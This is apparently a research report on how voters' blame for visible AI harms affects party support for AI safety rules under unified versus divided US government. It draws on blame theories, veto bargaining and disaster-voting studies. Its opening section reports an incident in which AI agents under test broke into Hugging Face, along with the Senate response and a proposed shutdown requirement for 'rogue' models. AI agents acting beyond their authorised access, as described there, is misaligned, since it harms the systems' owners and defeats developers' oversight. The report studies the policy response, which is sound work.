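# How blame for visible AI harms shapes which parties back safety regulation

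## How a visible AI harm could become a party's demand for rules

A visible AI harm is damage linked to an AI system that the public learns about from the news or experiences directly. It may be an accident, a fraud carried out with AI, or a lost job. Voters can blame the company that built the system, the person who used it, the president, Congress, or nobody. Their choice could matter a good deal for policy, because politicians have more reason to change position when they expect to be blamed. Researchers know much less about whether it does matter, or how the answer changes when two parties share control of the government.

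A US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 shows how open the question of blame can be. It followed a break-in at Hugging Face, an AI startup, by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the agents. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that the chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay: "if you break it, you pay for it." Hawley had already called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, pointed out that criminal statutes traditionally require proof that a human intended the act, and with an autonomous system there may be no such human. He urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a company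 owes damages even if nobody proves fault, for cases where agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

The senators did not divide by party. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, both worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that Beijing would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Outside the hearing, ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) described a Republican and a Democrat sending OpenAI separate demands on the same day, and *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a bipartisan bill to make leading AI firms build a shutdown switch. In these episodes the blame fell on a company, which politicians of either party can blame without blaming a colleague. That may partly explain why they agreed so easily. These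 episodes don't show what happens once voters start to blame someone who holds office.

### Five links from harm to law

For a harm like this to end in a party's support for safety rules, and then in a law, five things would normally have to happen:

1. The public notices the harm.
2. People form a view of what caused it.
3. They hold some office or party responsible, either for causing the harm or for failing to prevent it.
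4. A party finds that backing rules pays.
5. Enough of the people with the power to block a law agree to it.

This process can fail at any step. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat at the September hearing, worried that many agent incidents may never become public, in which case none of the later steps happen. The easiest step to overlook is the one from judging who caused the harm to judging whether elected officials should have prevented it. A voter may be quite sure that OpenAI caused the breach and still have no opinion on whether the president or Congress should have prevented it. Blame attribution, meaning a person's judgment of who is responsible for a bad outcome, covers both judgments, so a survey whose only question is "Who is to blame?" will mix them up.

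The links also don't have to come in this order. Hawley opened an investigation without waiting for an election, and politicians who expect voters to become angry can act before they do.

Some evidence suggests that people can want a law without having settled on a culprit, which fits the chain badly. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn mainly from the press. Incidents with no known maker, mostly deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), showed the greatest demand for legislation. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system, and so was an obvious culprit, drew few formal responses or none. Perhaps people turn to legislators when there is nobody to sue. But the database holds only what contributors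 submit, and Richards and colleagues warn that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics, so this evidence is tentative.

### Accident, misuse and disruption

Who people blame depends on the kind of harm. In an accident, the system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, as at Hugging Face, and people suspect the developer first. In misuse, someone uses a working system to do harm, such as running a scam. The user is the obvious culprit, though people may also ask why the developer's safeguards didn't prevent it. In disruption, the system does what its buyer paid for but harms someone else, typically a worker who loses their job. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the harm often can't be traced to a single day. Blame could fall on the employer that made the decision, the developer that sold the tool, or the government that allowed or encouraged both.

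Sometimes the government itself uses the AI. If software at a benefits office wrongly cuts off payments, the harm is easy to trace to officeholders because officials chose and ran the system.

People may not distinguish accidents from misuse as sharply as these definitions do. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro (2026) asked participants to judge cause and blame in chains of events where a human and an AI system together led to a harmful outcome. Participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the human had set both the goal and the means. They also judged the developer highly causal despite its distance from the outcome, which reduced what they assigned to the user but not to the AI. If people judge real events the same way, developers could be blamed for misuse as well as accidents. The experiment covered only users, developers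 and AI systems, so it doesn't show whether people would go on to blame officials.

Legislators already discuss AI's disruption of work, but rarely. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than one speech in a hundred dealt with AI and work. Among mentions of policy responses, 55.2 percent were of investment and adoption, 21.8 percent of regulation or restriction, and only 2.3 percent of compensation for people who lose out. Parties in government tended to describe AI as an opportunity, while opposition parties tended to emphasise threat and regulation. This difference held after the analysis controlled for party family, country and year.

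A government that expects voters to blame it for job losses might well play down the threat. But ministers also have to promote growth and defend their technology strategies, so they would give the same speeches even if they did not fear blame. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and speeches about work may be a poor guide to how parties react to an accident.

### Worry, demand and votes

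Regulatory demand means pressure from voters or politicians for binding rules. People who worry about AI may not want a law, and those who do may not base their vote on it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it requires regulation, as did those who knew more about it. Political ideology and trust in government made no difference. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which deals with attitudes to European Union rules, found that the link between concern about AI and support for legal requirements was largely explained by whether respondents thought current policy adequate. People who are worried but believe the existing rules are sufficient have little reason to ask for more.

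That judgment matters for blame because people who decide that current policy falls short are already close to faulting whoever made it. If ideology does not predict support, then voters have not fixed either party's position in advance. That condition is far from certain in the United States, where parties have absorbed many issues that were once nonpartisan. Both findings are also correlations from surveys, and agreeing with a statement on a seven-point scale doesn't commit the respondent to anything.

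Votes are harder to change than opinions. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how much an issue weighs in people's votes, as distinct from what they think about it. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes that year's midterm campaign as centred on the cost of living and perceived corruption. A voter could fear AI, favour strict rules and still vote based on the price of food. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, saw no single Democratic mandate on AI in the result.

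A party deciding whether to back rules also has donors to consider, as well as voters. Franzen notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave $25 million in 2025 to a fund that supports President Donald Trump. Politicians can also respond to public concern without making binding rules. The accord on advanced AI that the White House announced in September 2026 relies on commitments by the companies.

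### Who can pass a law and who can stop one

A federal law normally needs majorities in the House of Representatives and the Senate, plus the president's signature. Under unified government, one party, called the governing party, holds the presidency and both chambers. Under divided government, the president's party lacks a majority in at least one chamber, so the president's party and the congressional majority can each blame the other. The same terms apply in the states, with a governor in place of the president. The out-party is the party that does not hold the presidency or governorship, even if it controls the legislature. Divided government has been more common in Washington, covering about 34 of the past 52 years according to Voronoi, a data-graphics site.

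Republicans have held the presidency, the Senate and the House since January 2025. They took the Senate and kept the House in the election that returned Trump to the presidency (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, and control is divided from January 2027, when the new Congress meets. Every AI harm of 2025 and 2026 therefore happened under a unified Republican government.

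The president can veto a bill by refusing to sign it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. When asked before the election about losing Congress, Trump said "I'll become Mr. Veto", but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

Senators can also hold up most bills by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending the debate takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, as the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains. Brookings' *What is the Senate filibuster* (2019) lists exceptions for nominations and certain budget bills. Senate rules limit what else these budget bills may contain, so a safety rule for AI developers would be hard to include.

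In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson calculates how many Republican votes Democrats need in 2027. With 56 senators and an estimated 259 representatives, they need four Republican senators to bring most bills to a vote, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies the filibuster, suggested that a bill written to win four Republican senators might have to change so much that it attracted a dozen or more. That would be enough to override a veto in the Senate, but the House would still need 31 Republican votes. Democrats may also pass popular bills that they expect to be vetoed, to show voters what they would do after 2028. A party can therefore back AI rules, sincerely or cynically, without any of them becoming law.

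The Senate's 60-vote threshold makes it unclear whom to blame even under unified government. Republicans went into the 2026 election with 53 senators, so they needed seven more votes to pass most bills, and Brookings observes that the threshold helps majority leaders shift blame for inaction to the minority. A voter angry that Congress had passed no AI law could not assume that the governing party alone had refused to pass one.

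States can act when Congress does not, unless a federal law or order preempts them, meaning it blocks them from making or enforcing their own rules. Congress twice declined to preempt state AI laws before Trump signed an executive order against them in December 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review. The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither the order nor the administration's later moves are statutes. Experts cited in the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* expected the order to create administrative obstacles for states and probably end up in litigation.

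Preemption also makes it hard to tell who supports regulation. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a national framework for governing advanced AI. The bill would also bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By November, its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, wanted a federal floor that would let more protective state laws stand. One legislator might vote for the July version to get national safety rules, and another to get rid of stricter state ones. A count of votes for "AI regulation" by party would treat both as supporters.

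### What each kind of evidence can show

Theories of blame and bargaining derive predictions from assumptions about voters and politicians. They can explain why the same harm might lead one party to demand rules under unified government and a different party to do so under divided government, but they cannot establish that real voters behave as assumed. Election returns show how people voted, but they combine the effects of every grievance, and AI has so far been a small one.

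Experiments are the best way to show cause and effect. A researcher describes a harm to participants, randomly varies one detail, such as who built the system or which party governs, and compares their answers. Experiments are less realistic than real events, though, because participants reading a paragraph see no competing headlines and hear no party leader explaining whom to blame. Polls can show how opinion varies across a whole population, but the answers depend on the wording of the questions.

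Historians can trace the harm from a pre-AI disaster all the way to a statute. They have to choose disasters carefully, because the ones people remember are often the ones that produced laws. Recent AI incidents can be studied without relying on analogy, but there are few of them, and most have not had time to lead to legislation or affect an election.

No study appears to have tested every step from a visible AI harm to a party's demand for rules. Carro examines judgments of cause, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* support for rules, and Chueri and Törnberg what parties say in parliaments. These studies cover different people and different kinds of harm, so combining their results means assuming that a person who blames a developer in an experiment would also blame a senator when voting. Nobody seems to have tested that assumption directly by following the same voters from the first news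 of an accident to their next ballot.

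## What theories of blame and bargaining predict

The main theories of political blame come from work on recessions, unpopular budget cuts and presidential vetoes. Applied to a visible AI harm, their predictions conflict. Some imply that a party in full control has the most reason to back safety rules, because voters know whom to blame. Others imply that party control hardly matters, or that politicians who fear blame will prefer almost any other response to passing a rule.

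### Clarity of responsibility

Powell and Whitten's *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting* (1993) tried to explain why growth, inflation and unemployment affect the government's popularity within many democracies, yet comparisons between countries had found only weak and inconsistent effects. They argued that voters in some countries can't easily tell who is responsible for the economy. Political scientists use the term "clarity of responsibility" for how easily voters can tell which party had the power to prevent or cause an outcome. Clarity is high when one disciplined party governs alone, and low when parties share power in a coalition or the opposition controls a second chamber. *Is 'Clarity of Responsibility' Important for Economic Voting?*, a later article that revisits the hypothesis, reports that the original study found voters held governing parties responsible for the economy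 when clarity was high, but not when it was low.

The argument assumes that voters notice the outcome, believe a government could have changed it, know which party held power, and care enough to vote on it. The second assumption is weakest for AI. People generally expect governments to manage the economy, but they may not yet expect them to prevent AI accidents. If they don't, control of Congress won't affect which party they blame.

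Clarity can also change over time within one country. A later article with nearly the same title, *A cross-national analysis of economic voting*, measures clarity by combining long-term institutional features with shorter-term ones. This measure suits the United States, where control of Congress will change between December 2026 and January 2027 under the same constitution.

If the assumptions hold, the governing party should lose more votes over an AI harm under unified government than either party would lose over the same harm under divided government. Researchers have tested this idea on election results. But the prediction is only about votes. For a party to respond with regulation, it must also believe that passing a rule will reduce the blame.

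### Ways to avoid blame without passing a rule

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. This is because voters have a negativity bias, meaning they are more sensitive to losses than to gains. If a rule would help one group of voters and hurt another of the same size, a cautious senator will not pursue it.

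Politicians who want to avoid blame have reason to do nothing about AI until it causes visible harm. A safety rule imposes costs that companies will complain about, and nobody sees the disasters it prevents. After a visible harm, doing nothing becomes riskier for them.

Even then, politicians have several ways to avoid blame. Weaver's list includes keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck, and "jumping on the bandwagon", which means deserting an unpopular position for a popular one. Only the last leads at all reliably to support for binding rules, and it is easier to blame an AI company, as senators did after the Hugging Face break-in, than to support such rules.

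Politicians can also prepare for blame before a damaging event. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, distinguish this preparation from what officeholders do afterward. Officeholders preparing for blame try to keep the problem out of public view and to make someone else responsible if it surfaces. For example, officials who grant early parole to potentially dangerous criminals often rely on expert commissions to back up their decisions. With AI, an advisory body or voluntary commitments from companies could shift some of the blame for the next accident away from a politician.

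Hinterleitner and Sager also point out that officeholders react to the threat they perceive, which may differ from the real one. A governing party with a large, safe majority might therefore ignore a harm for which voters clearly hold it responsible. This complicates the clarity argument, because the conditions that make a party easy to blame can also make it feel secure.

Recent evidence supports part of Weaver's premise. In *Blameocracy*, Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini (2025) used a language model to classify 4.2 million congressional tweets from 2012 to 2023. More than a third blamed or credited political actions for outcomes, and most of the political benefit came from blame. Support for politicians rose after days on which they only blamed others. However, these gains went to the accusers, and the study doesn't show that the accused respond by changing policy.

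Other experiments suggest that deflecting blame may not help politicians. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that elected executives who claimed blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. A president who understood this would deflect blame less often than Weaver expects. *The Effects of Blaming Others for Legislative Inaction* found no net electoral effect when individual legislators blamed others for gridlock, although a coordinated effort might still improve their party's standing relative to its opponents. Party leaders may therefore gain more from a long dispute over AI than most of their members do.

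### Whether one party comes to own AI safety

Issue ownership is a lasting public belief that one party handles a given issue better. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, expected candidates to emphasise the issues on which their party has the better reputation. In this theory, campaigns work largely by changing which issues voters use to compare the candidates. Whether or not it held power, a party that owned AI safety would want to talk about every accident, and its opponents would want to change the subject.

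Some issues, however, have no permanent owner. In *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000*, Petrocik and colleagues (2003) call these performance issues and list them as the state of the economy, the conduct of officials and national security. Who benefits depends on events, because a candidate can claim credit in good times or blame the opposition in bad ones.

AI safety looks more like a performance issue so far. In the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg analysed, opposition parties emphasised threat and regulation even after controlling for party family. A change of government would be a better test. If a party demanded AI rules in opposition and dropped that demand after winning the presidency, while its rival did the reverse, issue ownership would be a poor explanation. The United States will provide only a partial test in 2027, because the Democrats will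 gain Congress but not the White House.

### The legislators whose votes decide

Keith Krehbiel's theory of pivotal politics focuses on which individuals can block a law, however much a party wants it. Cameron and McCarty (2004) review the models of veto power that the theory builds on in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*.

Bargaining models can represent AI policy as a line from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict rules). Each politician has a preferred point on the line and favours whichever of two policies is closer to it. If current policy is q and the president prefers p, the president will accept any bill between q and 2p − q, the point equally far from p on the other side. For example, if current policy is 2 and the president prefers 4, the president will accept any bill between 2 and 6.

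Congress can sometimes go further. The override pivot is the legislator whose vote decides whether Congress can overturn a veto. If that legislator prefers 5, the same formula gives a limit of 8. A Congress that prefers 9 therefore passes a bill at 8, and the president signs it because a veto would fail.

Suppose current policy is already at 5, which is too strict for the president and exactly what the override pivot wants. No stricter bill can become law, even if the majority wants one. If an AI accident moves the override pivot from 5 to 6, policy can rise to 7. If the accident only makes people who already wanted 9 angrier, policy stays at 5. Blame leads to a law only when it changes the position of someone whose support the bill needs.

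Krehbiel also accounted for the filibuster. Because a Senate majority rarely has enough votes of its own to end debate, he concluded that gridlock is normal under both unified and divided government. By Stevenson's figures, if all the Democrats vote together in 2027, the filibuster will give the deciding vote to the fourth most willing Republican senator.

The number of vetoes is a poor measure of who has power. In these models, when everyone knows everyone else's preferences, Congress never sends a bill that the president will veto, but the threat of a veto still shapes every bill. The president could therefore have influenced AI bills even in a year when none were vetoed.

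Presidents can also change policy on their own, and Foster (2020), in *Anticipating unilateralism*, models how Congress behaves when it expects them to. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws could change which federal laws legislators accept. Suppose it lowered the strictness of regulation in practice from 5 to 3. A legislator who prefers 6 would once have rejected a federal law at 4, but would now accept it because it is stricter than 3. More legislators would then support federal regulation, but the resulting law could still be weaker than the state rules were before the order.

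### Bills that Congress wants the president to veto

The bargaining models discussed so far assume that politicians care only about policy. *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty 2000) adds an audience of voters who don't know how extreme the president is. Congress does know, and it wants the president to look extreme, while the president wants to look moderate. So Congress sometimes writes a bill it knows the president will veto, even though both would prefer some compromise to current policy.

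Suppose a typical voter prefers 7 on the same line, a moderate president would prefer 5, and an extreme president would prefer 1. If the voter sees a 30 percent chance that the president is extreme, the expected distance between them is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2, or 3.2. In the model only an extreme president vetoes the bill, so a veto raises the distance by 2.8, to 6. But if the voter already saw a 90 percent chance, the expected distance was 5.6, and the veto adds only 0.4. The tactic works best against a president whom voters believe is moderate.

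It is hard to say whether this describes Trump. Voters may learn little from a veto if they have already heard about the order against state AI laws, but they may learn more if they have heard only about the September accord with AI companies.

Cameron and McCarty add that the president must care more about the policy than Congress does, since otherwise Congress would prefer to have the law. But if the difference is too large, the bill stops being a credible signal to voters. The model also predicts more of these vetoes in election years, when both sides care less about policy and more about votes.

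As the model predicts, Groseclose and McCarty found that vetoes of major bills between 1956 and 1992 each lowered the president's approval by about two percentage points. But approval would also fall if voters wanted the bill, whatever Congress had intended.

Gilmour, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, came closer to testing intentions. Charles Cameron's rival explanation is that Congress misjudges what the president will accept, then makes concessions and tries again. Gilmour therefore took vetoes from six Congresses under divided government and looked at what newspapers had expected when each bill passed. Observers had called 30 of the vetoes certain, the president had threatened another 17, and only 13 were uncertain. These expectations were reliable, since reporters had called none of the 86 contested bills that became law a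 certain veto, and only one of those bills had passed under a veto threat.

This shows that Congress usually expected the veto, but not that it wanted one. Some of the vetoes that were certain in advance killed spending bills that Republican leaders in the mid-1990s would have preferred to see signed. Gilmour judged that 28 vetoes, more than a third of the important ones, looked like attempts to get the other side blamed. Cameron had found only five clear cases between 1945 and 1992. Gilmour was the only person who classified the bills, and judgments about motive are the hardest to check.

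The out-party may also prefer to pass nothing. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, describes the reasoning of a party that expects to do better at the next election: "why give away something now—just pour on the blame." Because so many people can block a law, the usual result is stalemate. Weaver thinks a commission can end a stalemate when the parties disagree only modestly on substance and need political cover for an unpopular decision. A commission helped rescue Social Security in 1983, but the programme was months away from being unable to pay full benefits, a kind of deadline that AI safety doesn't have.

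Gilmour describes how Congress can pass a law and still keep a grievance, getting "both a bill and an issue". It first sends the president a bill that will be vetoed, then passes a weaker version that the president will sign. In that case, the fight delays a law but doesn't prevent it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a party backs a safety rule when

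s × r × v > c

Here s is the share of voters who weigh the harm when they vote, r is the party's share of the blame, and v is the part of that blame the party removes by acting. The party's loss from reduced donations and angry allies is c, in percentage points of the vote.

Let s be 4 percent, v be 0.5 and c be 1 point. Under unified government the governing party carries most of the blame, so let r be 0.7. Acting then saves 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4 points, which is more than c, so the party acts. Under divided government the president's party shares the blame with Congress, so let r be 0.4. Acting then saves 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 points, which is less than c, so the party does nothing.

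The form of control matters here only when s is between about 2.9 and 5 percent. If fewer voters care, the party does nothing in either case, and if more do, it acts in both. The result also assumes that the rule can pass. If it can't, and voters give less credit for a failed attempt, so that v is 0.2, even the governing party saves only 0.56 points and has no reason to try.

This leaves out the other party, which may gain more from the grievance than from a law. Suppose companies carry 0.3 of the blame in both cases. Under unified government, the governing party carries the other 0.7. Under divided government, the president's party carries 0.4 and the out-party, which now runs Congress, carries 0.3. The out-party values the rule at 1.2 points of the vote. It also cares about its lead, meaning how much more support the harm takes from its opponent than from itself.

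Under unified government, the governing party loses 2.8 points because of the harm, and a law would halve that loss. The governing party wants the law but needs out-party votes to end a filibuster. By helping, the out-party would give up 1.4 points of its lead for a rule it values at 1.2 points, so it refuses and no law passes. If voters don't notice the refusal, the out-party loses no support for it.

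Under divided government the out-party has three options. Suppose a veto shifts 0.1 of the blame from Congress to the president's party.

| Out-party's choice | Blame costs the president's party | Blame costs the out-party | Out-party's lead | Lead plus value of a law |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass nothing | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pass a moderate bill that the president signs | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
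| Pass a strict bill that the president vetoes | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The out-party does best by passing the moderate bill. If the president signs it, the president's party loses 0.8 points from blame and 1 point from donors and allies, for a total of 1.8. A veto would lose the party 2.0 points, so the president signs. The president would veto a strict bill that lost the party 2 points from donors and allies, because the total loss from signing would then be 2.8. A law now passes under divided government but not under unified government, which reverses the first result.

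The reversal is sensitive to how much blame a veto shifts. If a veto shifted 0.2 of the blame, the out-party would lead by 2.0 points after a veto, so it would choose the strict bill, and no law would pass under either form of control. The president's party would also rather never receive the moderate bill, because it loses only 1.6 points if nothing passes. In the 2027 Senate, a law would therefore need at least four Republican senators who wanted it for their own reasons, or who expected voters to punish a filibuster as they would a veto.

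### Rival predictions

These theories are about which party wants a rule, while theories of focusing events and policy windows are about when a law becomes possible. A fair test of these theories would compare harms of similar size and visibility. In the table, "rules" means binding requirements. The out-party and the congressional majority will be the same party from January 2027, but they have separate rows because a party decides separately how to campaign and which bills to pass.

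| Who | Prediction | What would count against it | Rival prediction | What would count against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing party, unified | Backs rules because it carries most of the blame (clarity) | It backs rules no more often than the president's party does under divided government | Blames a company or hands the problem to an outside body (blame avoidance) | It passes rules even when it has an obvious company to blame |
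| Out-party, unified | Withholds its votes and campaigns on the harm (blame trap) | It helps pass the governing party's bill shortly before an election it expects to win | Votes for any bill it prefers to current policy (pivotal politics) | It blocks a bill that its own members had called an improvement |
| President's party, divided | Resists rules because Congress shares the blame (clarity) | It backs rules as readily as a governing party does | Accepts a moderate bill to avoid the blame for a veto (worked example) | The president vetoes a popular, moderate bill |
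| Congressional majority, divided | Sends the president bills it expects to lose, especially in election years (blame game) | It softens its first bill enough to secure the president's signature | Seeks a law and makes concessions after a veto (sequential bargaining) | It sends the same bill again or drops the subject |
| Out-party, divided | Demands rules until it wins the presidency (performance issue) | It demands rules just as strongly once it holds the presidency | Emphasises AI safety only if voters trust it more on the issue (issue ownership) | It campaigns on AI safety while voters trust its opponents more |
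| Both parties, either form | A law passes only when the deciding legislators prefer it, whoever is in control (pivotal politics) | Similar harms lead to laws far more often under one form of control, although the deciding legislators hold similar views | The form of control changes how often laws pass (clarity) | Laws follow similar harms equally often under both forms |

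## Votes after bad outcomes under unified and divided government

If voters judge a party more harshly when it controls the whole government, it should lose more votes after a recession or flood than it would under divided government. Researchers have looked for this difference mainly in economic data, and only some have found it. Natural disasters resemble AI accidents more closely than recessions do, but researchers studying disasters have rarely considered who controls Congress. They have learned more about whether a party wins votes by preventing harm, and election returns suggest that it wins very few.

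### Recessions and state budgets

Powell and Whitten based their conclusion about clarity of responsibility on 102 elections. That is a small sample given how much the elections differed in country, year and degree of clarity, so a few unusual ones could strongly affect the result. Royed, Leyden and Borrelli retested the hypothesis in *Is ‘Clarity of Responsibility’ Important for Economic Voting?*, using alternative measures and more recent elections, and did not reproduce the result.

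*Clarifying Clarity of Responsibility* faults almost all of this research for analysing high-clarity and low-clarity elections in separate samples. Suppose an extra point of economic growth gains the government 1.0 point of the vote where clarity is high and 0.6 points where it is low, and each estimate has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.4. The first effect is statistically significant and the second is not, yet the gap between them could easily be chance. The paper's own analysis of a large pool of elections found signs of a difference, but neither formal rules nor the distribution of power significantly changed the effect of growth on votes.

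Researchers may have measured the wrong kind of clarity by focusing on the formal division of power. Hobolt, Tilley and Banducci, in *Clarity of Responsibility: How Government Cohesion Conditions Performance Voting* (2013), separated that division from the cohesion of the governing parties. They found that voters judged governments on performance more when the government was cohesive, while the formal rules made little difference. If this holds in the United States, one-party control may not be enough to make a party easy to blame. Congress twice declined to block state AI laws before President Trump moved against them by executive order, and voters who saw that disagreement might not have thought Republicans had a common policy on AI.

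Voters may also credit or blame whoever appears to be making the proposals. *Collective Decision Making and the Economic Vote* (Duch and Falcó-Gimeno, 2021) used 297 surveys from 28 democracies between 1988 and 2010 to study coalition governments. The prime minister's party usually takes most of the credit or blame for the economy. But where each party runs its own ministries without much interference, some of that credit or blame shifts to the finance minister's party. By the same logic, American voters might blame whichever party they think sets AI policy, even if another party controls one or both chambers of Congress.

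This requires some knowledge of which officials are responsible for what. Survey respondents in 19 countries were asked to pick their finance minister from four names. At least half chose correctly in most countries, but fewer than a third did in the United States. An official in charge of AI policy would probably be even less familiar.

The best evidence that unified government matters comes from the American states, which differ from one another much less than countries do. Leyden and Borrelli (1995), in *The Effect of State Economic Conditions on Gubernatorial Elections*, found that unemployment affected the vote for a governor's party far more when that party also controlled both legislative chambers. Lowry, Alt and Ferree (1998), in *Fiscal Policy Outcomes and Electoral Accountability in American States*, similarly found that voters punished the governor's party for failing to balance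 the budget, and punished it most when it also controlled the legislature.

Studies conflict on whether divided government shields presidents from blame. *Presidential Approval and the Mixed Blessing of Divided Government* (Nicholson, Segura and Woods, 2002) found that presidents were more popular under divided government, which is consistent with Congress taking some of the blame. *Divided Government and Economic Voting* (Norpoth, 2001) found that voters held the president's party responsible for the economy even when the other party controlled Congress. Both could be right, because people can blame several institutions in a poll, but a presidential ballot gives them only one way to express their irritation. If an AI accident happened in 2027, having a Democratic Congress to share the blame might help Trump's approval rating without helping the Republican candidate in 2028.

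Power can also be divided between levels of government, as when Washington and the states both regulate AI. *A research note on accountability and institutional clarity* (2022) reports that this division also changes how much a governing party's support depends on its performance, and that the effect varies by policy area. So even a precise estimate of how much unified government matters when voters judge unemployment would not show how much it matters when they judge AI harms.

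### Storm damage and requests for help

After a severe storm, a governor can ask the president to declare a federal disaster, which makes federal money available. The president alone decides whether to agree. In *Make It Rain?*, Gasper and Reeves (2011) used this procedure to separate the effect of storm damage on votes from the effect of politicians' responses. They studied county results in elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006, together with storm damage, declarations and refusals in the six months before each vote. They compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings.

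The table gives their estimates in percentage points of the vote. The damage in the first row is an example, calculated from their results.

| Event in the six months before the election | Governor's vote | Vote for the president's party |
|---|---:|---:|
| Storm damage of $20,000 per 10,000 residents | −1.3 | −0.25 |
| One disaster declaration in the county | +4.0 | +0.5 |
| President refuses the governor's request | +2.7 | −0.9 |

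Voters punished presidents and governors for weather damage, but they usually responded more strongly to what the officials did afterward. For governors, a single disaster declaration affected the vote more than the damage did in every case in the data. If AI accidents work the same way, the vote loss would depend less on the accident than on the government's response in the following weeks. A quick, visible response could protect a governing party even without a safety rule.

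The refusals are the most relevant evidence on divided government. When a president refused a governor's request, voters received nothing from either official, yet the governor gained votes and the president lost them. Voters seem to have known who had tried to help and who had refused, despite the shared responsibility. The law makes this unusually easy because one named official makes the request and another decides on it. A president who vetoes an AI safety bill after an accident would be in a similar position. When a bill dies in a Senate filibuster, it is much harder for voters to tell who was responsible.

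Other evidence suggests that voters are less able to assign credit and blame. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that voters did not significantly reward governors for federal relief spending, although the study measured money spent rather than disaster declarations. Gasper and Reeves also describe a study of the 1965 mayoral election in New Orleans, which followed Hurricane Betsy. The mayor did no worse in flooded precincts than in dry ones, and some residents told interviewers that they didn't know whether the mayor or the federal government should have built better levees. AI has no equivalent of the disaster declaration, so voters after an AI accident may resemble those residents more than the voters who noticed a president's refusal to issue a declaration.

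### Losses among opponents

Average effects hide large differences between places. Hurricane Sandy reached the northeastern United States days before the 2012 presidential election, so little federal relief could arrive before the vote. *Natural Disasters, ‘Partisan Retrospection,’ and U.S. Presidential Elections* (Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020) compares the damage in each county with the change in Barack Obama's vote since 2008. It separates counties where Obama won more than 55 percent in 2008, counties where he won less than 45 percent, and swing counties in between.

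Hurricane Sandy caused nearly $15,000 of damage per 10,000 residents in the median affected county. Heersink and colleagues estimate that this much damage lowered Obama's vote share by about 1.3 points in counties that already opposed him, but only about 0.1 points in counties that supported him. The effect in swing counties fell in between. Heersink and colleagues found a similar split when they reanalysed Gasper and Reeves's presidential data for 1972 to 2004. In the Sandy analysis, the difference between supportive and opposing counties was not statistically significant in some of the more demanding checks, so its exact size is uncertain.

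County results cannot show whether the president's opponents changed their minds or turned out in larger numbers. Either way, a president or senator has reason to care about the losses, because a vote lost in a hostile county counts as much in a statewide race as a vote lost anywhere else.

A House Republican from a safe district might lose almost no support after an AI accident under a Republican president, even if the party lost a point nationally. Overriding a veto in 2027 would take the votes of 31 House Republicans. Unless many House Republicans represent competitive districts, voters' blame of the president might not sway enough of them, and a bill's supporters would have to persuade them on its merits.

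### The shark attacks of 1916

The best-known claim that voters punish politicians for bad luck is about shark attacks. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people off New Jersey. Tourists stayed away, leaving resorts 75 percent vacant in high season. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels compared the four counties that depended on beach tourism with the rest of the state, and estimated that the attacks cost President Woodrow Wilson about three percentage points of the vote in those counties that November.

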